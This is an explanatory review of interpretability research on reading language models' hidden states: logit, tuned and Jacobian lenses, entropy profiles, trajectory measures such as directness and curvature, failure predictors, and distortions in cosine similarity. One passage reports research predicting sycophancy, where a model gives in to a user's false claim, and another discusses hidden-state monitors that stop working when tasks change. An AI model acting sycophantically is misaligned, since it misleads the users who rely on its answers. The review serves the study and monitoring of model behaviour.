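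Decoding the hidden state at a given layer gives the next-token prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers. At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading "A B C A B", where the token "C" might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same directions that $U$ uses to compute logits. Suppose hidden states had two dimensions, and $U$ took the logit for "Paris" from the first and the logit for "Rome" from the second. A middle layer might store the answer Paris as (0, 2), which a later layer turns into (2, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the model's final output gives "Paris" a probability of 0.88, but the logit lens at the middle layer gives 0.88 to "Rome".

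The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects for this by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between this distribution and the model's final prediction, while the model itself stays fixed. In the two-dimensional example, training would make $A_\ell$ swap the two dimensions.

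### How far the lenses can be trusted

Both methods are several years old, and their faults are well known. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers was about 5% to 8% with the logit lens and 30% to 36% with a learned lens. The learned lens also showed the first sign of a completion six layers earlier in the same network, so the layer at which an answer seems to appear depends partly on the lens.

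The two lenses can even give opposite results for the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that the tuned lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens first in over 75% of cases at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third at the output. The logit lens mostly ranked rare tokens first. The paper interprets the common tokens as early guesses by the model. They could instead come from the tuned lens, which is trained to match the output and so will favour common words when a state contains little information. To check for this bias, Gupta and colleagues cut the weight of "the" in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still dominated the early readings. That makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show that later layers use the guesses.

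The layer at which a token first reaches the top rank also depends on the kind of token. With the tuned lens, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, but nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. If a refusal opens with a common function word and a compliant reply opens with a noun, their first tokens may reach the top rank at different layers for that reason alone.

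A lens that predicts the output well can be worse at showing the intermediate steps. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A middle layer may represent "heart", but a tuned lens could learn that such states usually lead to "four" and show "four" instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way. It proposes a Jacobian lens, which replaces $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ with $J_\ell h_\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change in $h_\ell$ on the final hidden states at that position and later ones, estimated over a thousand ordinary texts.

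*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are far smaller than the Claude models in the original experiments, so the replication may not contradict the original results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes the Jacobian lens as limited but useful, for instance for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour.

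The best lens depends on the purpose. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the logit lens identified the best layer for steering Gemma-2-2B, or came close, in four of five task families, while the tuned lens did so in only one. On analogies, the tuned lens picked a layer three away from the best one, and steering at that layer had 8% of the best layer's effect.

The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens may hardly matter for a coarse yes-or-no question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used both to judge whether a model had settled on the correct answer at each step of its reasoning, and they agreed at least 99.2% of the time. The logit lens agreed with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt so that the model can put it into words, on about 75% of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the correct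 answer. In that setting, then, a positive result from the logit lens was more reliable than a negative one.

A learned lens is fitted to one version of the model, which complicates comparisons between versions with different weights. If a researcher fits a separate lens to each version, part of any difference in the readings may come from the lenses, while a single lens used for both may suit one version better.

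### Entropy-Lens

Logit-lens readings are bulky, with a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, reduce each reading to its entropy. Each token then has an entropy profile of one number per layer:

$$\big(H(p_1),\, H(p_2),\, \dots,\, H(p_L)\big).$$

The last number is the ordinary entropy of the next-token prediction. Ali and colleagues interpret a rise between layers as the model expanding its set of candidate tokens, and a fall as pruning it. As a check, they counted how many of the most likely tokens it took to cover 60% of the probability at each layer. Changes in this count tracked changes in entropy fairly closely in four models, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88.

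Ali and colleagues measured the entropy of predictions at each layer in twelve models of 100 million to 9 billion parameters. The way entropy changed across layers depended on the model's family rather than its size. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell only near the end. Within a family, small and large models had similar curves when entropy was plotted against relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers.

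The profiles also differed between tasks. Ali and colleagues wrote 2,400 prompts that asked a model to continue a story, count its words or name its main subject. A simple classifier, which compares each profile with the most similar ones, identified the task with a score of 0.95 to 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. It distinguished poems, scientific texts and chat logs about as well.

These scores don't show that the model computes differently for each task, because the profiles came from generated text, and the text of a word count differs from that of a story. Ali and colleagues report that using the whole profile helps, but only a comparison on identical text would separate differences in computation from differences in wording. The logit lens's faults in early layers also affect the profiles, and, like any entropy measure, the profiles don't show which tokens are likely.

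Ali and colleagues then tested whether the rises and falls matter by skipping layers while models answered multiple-choice questions. They skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy, the layers with the largest falls, or random layers. In both Llama models they tested, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of four Gemma models, skipping the layers with the largest rises reduced accuracy more than skipping those with the largest falls. The fourth, Gemma-2-2B-it, showed the reverse.

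Skipping layers removes everything they do, not just their effect on entropy. Skipping random layers controls for the number of layers removed but not for their depth. Llama's entropy rises in the early layers, so the layer with the largest rise may simply be one that all later layers depend on. Comparing the effect of skipping it with the effect of skipping other layers at a similar depth would help settle this.

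### A signal that faded before the output

Layer-wise readings are most useful when a difference inside the model doesn't show in its output. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether a model can detect an earlier change to its own hidden states. The study used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and nine concepts, including cats, love and death.

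For each concept, they derived a vector by contrasting hidden states from prompts about the concept with states from neutral prompts. They added this vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a short, fixed opening exchange. They then removed the vector but kept the attention data stored from that exchange, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They measured the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is". Since the text was the same either way, only the stored data could carry information about the injection.

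With no further explanation in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so "no" remained by far the most likely answer. But the logit lens showed a large gap between runs with and without the injection in earlier layers. The gap appeared at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

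Adding information to the prompt made some of this signal appear in the output. One added document contained an explanation of how a transformer can draw on its earlier states, along with the abstract of a study in which Claude models detected injected concepts. With this document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% when a concept had been injected and 0.8% when none had. The same document had the opposite effect on a larger model from another family. The table gives detection accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection, so chance is 50%.

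| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none. The wording of the question also mattered. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter model only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% without any document. Adding meaningless filler text raised it to 84%, the best result for that model, so a better score doesn't have to come from a better explanation.

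Two controls suggest that the injection did more than make the model say "yes" more often. Random vectors of the same size raised "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. Under the prompt that described the injection correctly, answers to factual questions with obvious answers moved by less than 0.2 points. But on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points.

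The hidden states also contained information about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list, so that a general tendency to produce words about cats would not help. At layer 62, the readings carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of this information, though the model never identified cats or bread in that condition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such readings show that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection.

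*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports a similar gap between hidden states and answers. Its agents switched to the answer most of their peers gave, but their hidden states still represented the premise of their original answer. The study counts how often a relevant word appears among the top 100 tokens and subtracts the rate for an unrelated control to correct for chance.

### Testing what a lens shows

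The injection caused the difference in the layer-60 readings, because nothing else differed between the runs, but this doesn't show that the last layers suppress a "yes" the model had already reached. Later layers read the hidden state through their own attention and MLP weights, not through $U$, and those weights may respond to quite different parts of the vector. The token that ranks first at layer 10 may have no effect on later layers, and they may overwrite it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

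The choice of tokens to examine can also make an answer seem to appear earlier than it does. If a researcher reads only the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to 1, every layer seems to favour one of them. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word rather than either letter.

An answer that first appears in the lens at a late layer may have been present much earlier in a form the lens cannot translate. In the Anthropic paper on the Jacobian lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage that called for a past-tense verb. When the model only had to give the next word, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When it had to say when the events took place, "past" did appear.

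The same paper used interventions to test some of its readings. When the model had to think of a sport and "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, replacing the "Soccer" component of the hidden states with an equally large "Rugby" component made the model answer "Rugby".

Gupta and colleagues used a similar test to check whether a model answering a multiple-choice question first gathers the valid options and only later chooses between them, as their tuned-lens readings suggested. They took a hidden state from a question with the options "positive" and "negative" and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question with the options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. The lens predicted the layer of this switch well in three models but not in Llama-3-8B, where the word "neutral", which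 wasn't an option, stayed among the top tokens, so the rule for detecting the switch gave too late a layer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not run such a test on the fading signal. They suggest that post-training may discourage claims of self-awareness, that such claims may be rare in the original training text, or that the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They also cite Macar and colleagues, who found that removing a direction associated with refusal in Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. That supports the first explanation, but in a different model. One could test this directly in Qwen by copying the layer-60 signal from a run with an injection into a run without one, and then blocking what the last layers add. If the last layers suppress a "yes" that is present at layer 60, copying the signal alone should change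 the output very little, and blocking what those layers add should let "yes" reach the output.

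## Following hidden states from token to token

Following one token through the layers shows how a model forms a single prediction. To see how the model's internal state changes over a whole response, a researcher can fix one layer and follow its hidden state from token to token. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, then $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_N$ form a path with one point per token.

Each token has its own hidden state, so the word "path" can mislead if it suggests a single vector moving from one token to the next. Two neighbouring states may be far apart just because one token is a comma and the next is a noun.

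### Step size, directness and curvature

The step size is the distance between neighbouring states. Adding up the steps gives the path length $L$, and the distance from the first state to the last is the net displacement $\Delta$. Directness is their ratio:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad \Delta = \lVert h_N - h_0 \rVert, \qquad D = \frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that returns to its start has a directness of 0. A path that goes one unit east, one north and one west has a length of 3 but ends 1 unit from its start, so its directness is 1/3. Ecologists use the same ratio for animal tracks and call it the straightness index. *Human disturbance, preys and refuge cover shape top predator movements* applies it to wolves.

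Curvature measures how sharply the path turns. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the angle between one step and the next, averaged over three positions. With $v_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$, the angle is

$$c_t = \arccos\frac{v_{t+1}\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_t\rVert}.$$

The angle is 0° if the path continues straight and 180° if it reverses. Menger curvature, an alternative, is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. Unlike the angle, Menger curvature depends on scale, so doubling all distances halves it.

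Large angles between successive steps don't mean that the model has switched to a different answer or plan. States scattered independently around a fixed centre, with no progress in any direction, would typically produce angles of about 120°. Each middle state is the end of one step and the start of the next, so a step away from the centre tends to be followed by a step back. The angles also depend on the length of the context. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that paths through natural text straighten in the middle layers, and do so much more when the context is long. Lower curvature late in a conversation may therefore come from context length alone.

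### Why longer responses look less direct

Directness falls as a path gets longer, even if the way it moves stays the same. Suppose a path takes $N$ steps of length $s$, each in an independent random direction. The steps partly cancel out, and the average squared displacement is $Ns^2$. The typical displacement is therefore about $s\sqrt{N}$, while the path length is $sN$, so

$$D \approx \frac{s\sqrt{N}}{sN} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

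Directness is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. For states scattered around a fixed centre, it falls faster, as $1/N$, because the displacement doesn't grow. Real hidden states may not follow either rule, so researchers have to estimate the effect of length from data.

Models usually write longer responses to harder problems, so their paths will look less direct on those problems even if nothing else about the processing differs.

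### Difficulty and directness after correcting for length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tested whether difficulty is still related to directness after controlling for length. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). They compared each of six reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. Two of the reasoning models were compared with the same instruction-tuned model.

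To put difficulty on a continuous scale, they collected answers from 32 models and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time. The fitted difficulties agreed moderately with existing labels such as contest ratings (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56).

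Each of the compared models answered every problem five times. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded the hidden state at every tenth token in five layers, using only the text before the final answer. For each model and layer, they then fitted a line that predicts a problem's average directness from the logarithm of its average response length $N_i$:

$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

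The residual $\varepsilon_i$ shows how much more direct the path was than expected for its length. The final measure is the rank correlation between $\varepsilon_i$ and difficulty.

In an invented example, the line predicts a directness of 0.05 at 1,000 tokens and 0.02 at 10,000. An easy problem takes 1,000 tokens and its path has a directness of 0.04, while a hard one takes 10,000 and its path has a directness of 0.03. The hard problem's path is less direct than the easy problem's, but it is 0.01 above the line, while the easy problem's is 0.01 below it.

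The real data showed the same reversal. On programming problems, the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. The table gives the corrected medians for all three domains.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
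| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal in all three domains, but it is clear only in programming and satisfiability. In mathematics, the reasoning models' median is close to zero and the baselines' is still negative. In satisfiability, the baselines show almost the same relation as the reasoning models, so the two kinds of model differ clearly only in programming.

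The programming result appeared in all five layers and was much stronger among correct responses (+0.40) than among incorrect ones (+0.10). It also depends on how length is corrected for. Replacing $\log N$ with $1/\sqrt{N}$ barely changed the ranking of the models, but regressing the logarithm of directness on the logarithm of length, or comparing only responses of similar length, changed it greatly. The gap between reasoning models and baselines appeared with all four methods, though its size varied.

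Gjølbye and colleagues also measured how much the Menger curvature varied along each path. On programming problems, it varied less as difficulty rose for reasoning models, with a median corrected correlation of about −0.5. For baselines the median was near zero. They consider this measure more stable than directness, but its median correlation ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections. The study is therefore strong evidence that raw directness is misleading, but weaker evidence about how much reasoning models differ from their baselines.

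It also doesn't show what produces the difference. Three language models labelled the sentences of each programming response. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt statistically accounted for much of the relation between difficulty and directness. But a response's hidden states also depend on its text, so the path may differ simply because the model wrote different sentences. Running each baseline over its partner's text under teacher forcing would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

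One possible cause is the model's own representation of difficulty, which a linear probe could read from the hidden states. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Gjølbye and colleagues deleted the probe's direction from the recorded states and recalculated directness. The correlation barely changed, as expected, because removing one of 3,584 dimensions hardly affects the distances. In a more informative experiment, they pushed the model's states along the difficulty direction at several strengths while it reasoned, and separately along control directions. Stronger pushes didn't steadily change the correlation in either case, and the length of the reasoning stayed within 5%, which is evidence against that direction as the cause. They didn't test whether making paths more or less direct changes the answers.

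### Reading times and a three-word window

Measuring the path over a fixed number of words avoids the length problem. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a straight line to the hidden states of the previous three words and extended it by one word. For three points, the predicted state is

$$\hat h_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(4h_{t-1} + h_{t-2} - 2h_{t-3}\right),$$

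and the extrapolation error is the distance $\lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert$ between the actual and predicted states.

Barenholtz compared this error, taken from the middle layer of GPT-2, with the reading times of 181 people on ten stories. The error's correlation with surprisal was only 0.044. Among words with low surprisal, those with a high error took about 0.8% longer to read than those with a low error. Among words with a low error, those with high surprisal took about 4% longer than those with low surprisal. The error still helped predict reading times after Barenholtz controlled for surprisal and for each word's length, position and frequency, and the result held when two Pythia models replaced GPT-2. The error also improved predictions for garden-path sentences, where surprisal underpredicts the delay. But that test had only 24 items, and the effect weakened once the analysis accounted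 for differences between them.

The error may partly reflect how far the state moved rather than whether it departed from its path. In GPT-2, larger steps went with faster reading and larger errors with slower reading, but in Pythia both were related to reading speed in the same direction. The path at this layer also keeps little of its direction from one step to the next. The fitted direction had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.44 with the step to the current word but only 0.10 with the step after that, compared with 0.03 for random directions.

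Barenholtz's result shows that hidden states contain information about reading difficulty that surprisal leaves out. It does not show that the shape of their path affects what the language model writes, because Barenholtz did not alter the model.

### Predicting a correct answer from the start of a response

If paths differ between right and wrong answers, we might detect a failure before the model finishes. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, sampled three responses to each of 86 mathematics problems from three sizes of Qwen2.5. They summarised each path with seven features, including its average position, first and last states, average speed and variation in speed. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether the answer would be correct, and was tested on problems it had not seen.

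They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. After the first 20% of a response, the score was between 0.77 and 0.88. A fifth of a long response contains more tokens than a fifth of a short one, which could reveal the response's length, so they also used exactly 64 tokens from every response. This gave scores of 0.80 to 0.88, so length doesn't explain the early signal.

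Difficulty might explain these scores. Half of the 86 problems came from the easiest level of the test and half from the hardest, and the largest model solved 96% of the easy ones but 48% of the hard ones. The last column of the table gives the approximate score of a predictor that uses only a problem's level, calculated from each model's accuracy on the two levels.

| Model | Path features, first 20% | Path features, whole response | Problem's level alone |
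|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the level alone does better than the early path features. For the other two models, the features add some information, but this could still be finer detail about difficulty.

The paths carry information about difficulty. Masoomi and colleagues counted the independent directions needed to cover 95% of the variation along a path. In the largest model, the average was 155 for easy problems and 285 for hard ones, and this kind of count separated the two levels with scores of 0.90 to 0.96 across the three models. Length is a problem for this count too, because a path with more points can spread over more directions. Masoomi and colleagues checked that responses cut off at the token limit didn't create the gap, but this check doesn't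 remove the effect of length. When Gjølbye and colleagues corrected a similar count for length, its correlation with difficulty fell from 0.65 to 0.18 for reasoning models on programming problems.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows how well a problem's difficulty alone can predict whether a model will solve it. For each of 192,315 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the paper predicted success from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This method uses neither the text of the response nor that of the question, but it scored 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range that papers report for predictors based on internal states. None of those papers compared its predictor with one that used only the question.

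A better test compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) did this for the gap between logits, a measure of the model's certainty about each token. The score was 0.80 for pairs of responses to different questions but only 0.58 for pairs of responses to the same question. About 99% of all pairs came from different questions, so the overall score was also 0.80 despite the weaker result within questions. Masoomi and colleagues could not run this test reliably because, for most of their problems, the three responses were either all correct or all incorrect.

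### Why another study found the signal only late

For *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school-level word problems in numbered steps and recorded the hidden state just before each step began. Between steps 1 and 2, the state moved about 170 units whether the final answer was right or wrong. Between the last step and the answer, it moved 115 units in correct solutions and 102 in incorrect ones.

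| | Masoomi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Only the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics test | School-level word problems |
| Early features | First 20% of the response, or first 64 tokens | First two steps |
| Early score | 0.77–0.88 | 0.63 |
| Late score | 0.85–0.90 | 0.83 on average, 0.87 in the best layer |
| Check on length | Same number of tokens from every response | Step count alone; samples balanced for length |

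The two results need not conflict. The choice of problems is a more likely explanation for Masoomi and colleagues' higher scores than their choice of features. With only the easiest and hardest levels, anything that reveals the type of problem also predicts success, and the opening of a response can reveal that. School-level word problems probably vary less in difficulty, so the opening is less useful for prediction. Masoomi and colleagues' early features include the position of the states as well as their movement, but this probably isn't the main reason for the higher scores, because Sun and colleagues scored only 0.61 using the states themselves from steps 1 and 2. The studies also used different models, so only running both methods on the same responses would settle the question.

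Length doesn't explain the late signal. The number of steps alone scored 0.65, and balancing the sample for length lowered the path features' score by only about 0.02, to 0.847. But movement contributed little. The single state just before the answer scored 0.81 on average, and adding the last step's movement raised that to 0.83. By that point the model has usually written the calculation that determines its answer, so the states may differ because the text already contains a mistake.

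Other work also finds the clearest differences near the end of responses. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), how much hidden states changed from token to token differed between right and wrong responses mainly near the end. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tracked directions associated with uncertainty in Qwen3-8B. Right and wrong responses started at similar levels, but only the right ones shifted sharply towards confidence near the end. Both papers rescaled responses to a common length, so the ends line up, but the points compared come after different numbers of tokens.

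Position within a response can be informative by itself. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tried to find the step where reasoning failed. A score based on distances between hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.56, while a step's relative position alone reached 0.63 to 0.74.

Sun and colleagues also averaged the hidden states of correct solutions at each step, and when a new solution's state strayed too far from this average, they pushed it back towards the average. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. So changing the states at these points can change the answer. But the push changes both the state's position and the shape of the path, so the result doesn't show that the change in shape caused the gain.

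A hidden state from a failed attempt may contain what the model needs to answer correctly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied single hidden states from written reasoning into runs where the model answered directly. This sometimes produced a correct answer even when the original reasoning had led to a wrong one.

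### Learned summaries of the path

Directness and curvature are formulas chosen in advance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, instead train a small network to find a useful summary. An encoder $f$ compresses all the hidden states up to token $t$ in a middle layer, written $x_t$, into 128 numbers, which they call a macrostate. A second network $T$ predicts the next macrostate from the current one. Training minimises

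$$\big\lVert T(f(x_t)) - \bar f(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert_1,$$

where $\bar f$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The name comes from physics, where an effective theory describes a system through a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and pressure.

They trained this on GPT-OSS-20B as it solved mathematics problems, then sorted the macrostates into 64 clusters and 12 broader groups. The groups tended to last several tokens and to match stages of the work, such as setting up the problem or checking a result. The macrostates also predicted their successors better than raw hidden states did, but they were trained to do this, so the result doesn't show that the model itself computes with them.

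Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used macrostates to predict sycophancy in conversations where a user repeatedly pressed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to accept a false claim or abandon its position. A simple probe on the first 5% to 10% of a reply could predict better than chance whether the model would give in. Predictions were best when the encoder had also learned from replies labelled as sycophantic or not, so a summary that tracks the path well doesn't necessarily capture sycophancy well. The encoder could also use the whole preceding conversation, so some of the signal may come from what the user had said rather than from how the reply began.

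The steering experiments used the encoder trained on mathematics. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one by one. Pushing its hidden states towards a cluster associated with recalling formulas made it use $n(n+1)/2$ instead. Pushing them towards a cluster associated with resolving ambiguity produced the expected behaviour on 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 when steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, another method for finding interpretable directions. But steering could not make the model add the numbers from 1 to 61 one by one, which suggests that steering only selects among approaches the model might already take.

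These experiments show that changing the states associated with a macrostate can change how the model solves a problem. They don't test whether the macrostates that predicted sycophancy cause it. Testing that would require steering those states during the same kind of conversation.

### Using predictions to decide when to step in

A warning system needs a signal that reliably precedes failure, but the signal need not cause it. Sun and colleagues used their correctness predictor as a warning system. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points, because it disrupted many correct solutions. Inserting it only when the predictor flagged a likely error lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Prompting the model to write another step in those cases raised accuracy by 0.9 points, because it corrected 26 wrong answers and made 14 right ones wrong.

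Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, applied the idea to customer-service agents, recording one hidden state per turn. They measured the cosine of the angle between successive steps, which is negative when the path doubles back, and found lower values in failed conversations. Because failed conversations were also longer, the researchers compared them with successful ones turn by turn. They then had the agent write out its reasoning on the first two turns, and after that only when a rule triggered it. One rule applied when the path doubled back sharply, and the other when a measure of the path's spread crossed a threshold.

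Average success rose from 24.1% when the agent never reasoned at length to 39.6% with the better of the two rules in each setting. Much of that gain didn't require hidden states, since average success was 35.3% when the agent reasoned on every turn and 34.9% when it reasoned on only the first two. The remaining gain of about 4 points suggests that using the path to decide when to reason helped, though Liang and colleagues also picked the best threshold for each setting. Their rules controlled when the agent reasoned but didn't change the path itself, so the gain doesn't show that doubling back caused the failures.

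A monitor built on such an association may stop working when the task changes. Sun and colleagues' predictor scored 0.87 on the kind of problem it was trained on, 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.64 on general-knowledge questions. On the original problems, its score fell to 0.60 when the model no longer had to write in numbered steps.

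## Why distances between hidden states mislead

Step size, directness and similar measures all rely on distances between hidden states. So do simpler comparisons, such as how far a new system prompt moves the last state of a question. Researchers mostly use two measures. Euclidean distance, $\lVert a-b\rVert$, is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

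$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A cosine of 0.9 between hidden states usually isn't strong evidence that two texts put a model in similar states, even though two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

### The direction that hidden states share

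The hidden states of language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states in 21 base models. The average was between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where each model's languages overlapped most. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

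Much of the cosine similarity between hidden states can come from a mean vector that they all share. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Their Euclidean distance is 2 before and after the subtraction. Subtracting the mean therefore helps with cosines, although the result depends on which texts we used to compute the mean.

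Another correction uses the average cosine $\mu_0$ of unrelated pairs as a baseline and rescales a measured cosine $c$ to $(c-\mu_0)/(1-\mu_0)$. With a baseline of 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5 and a cosine of 0.90 becomes 0.

Neither correction spreads the remaining variation evenly. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes average cosine from IsoScore, which measures how evenly the states use all dimensions and doesn't change when the mean shifts. After centring, a few directions can still hold nearly all the variation, and distances then mostly reflect those directions.

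The choice of vector also affects how similar sentences appear. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated topics in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.9999 using their final states and 0.453 using averages over each sentence.

### Why averages over long texts look alike

To compare whole texts, researchers often average the hidden states of all tokens in each text and take the cosine between the averages. This cosine depends on the lengths of the texts even when the texts are unrelated.

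Write each token's state as $h_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared mean and $\varepsilon_i$ varies independently from token to token. Let $\mu$ have a squared length of 1, and let the variance of $\varepsilon_i$, summed over all dimensions, be 4. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged, but the independent parts partly cancel, and their expected squared length falls to $4/n$. The average therefore has a squared length of about $1 + 4/n$. The dot product of two such averages is about 1, because only $\mu$ is common to both. For texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, this gives

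$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/m}\,\sqrt{1+4/n}},$$

which is $1/(1+4/n)$ when the lengths are equal.

| Tokens in one text | Tokens in the other | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.96 |

The four-token text has a higher cosine with the long text than with another text of its own length. Real tokens aren't independent. The hidden states of a text about cooking, for example, may all shift in a common direction, and averaging preserves that shift. The cosine between two long texts on different subjects may therefore level off below 1.

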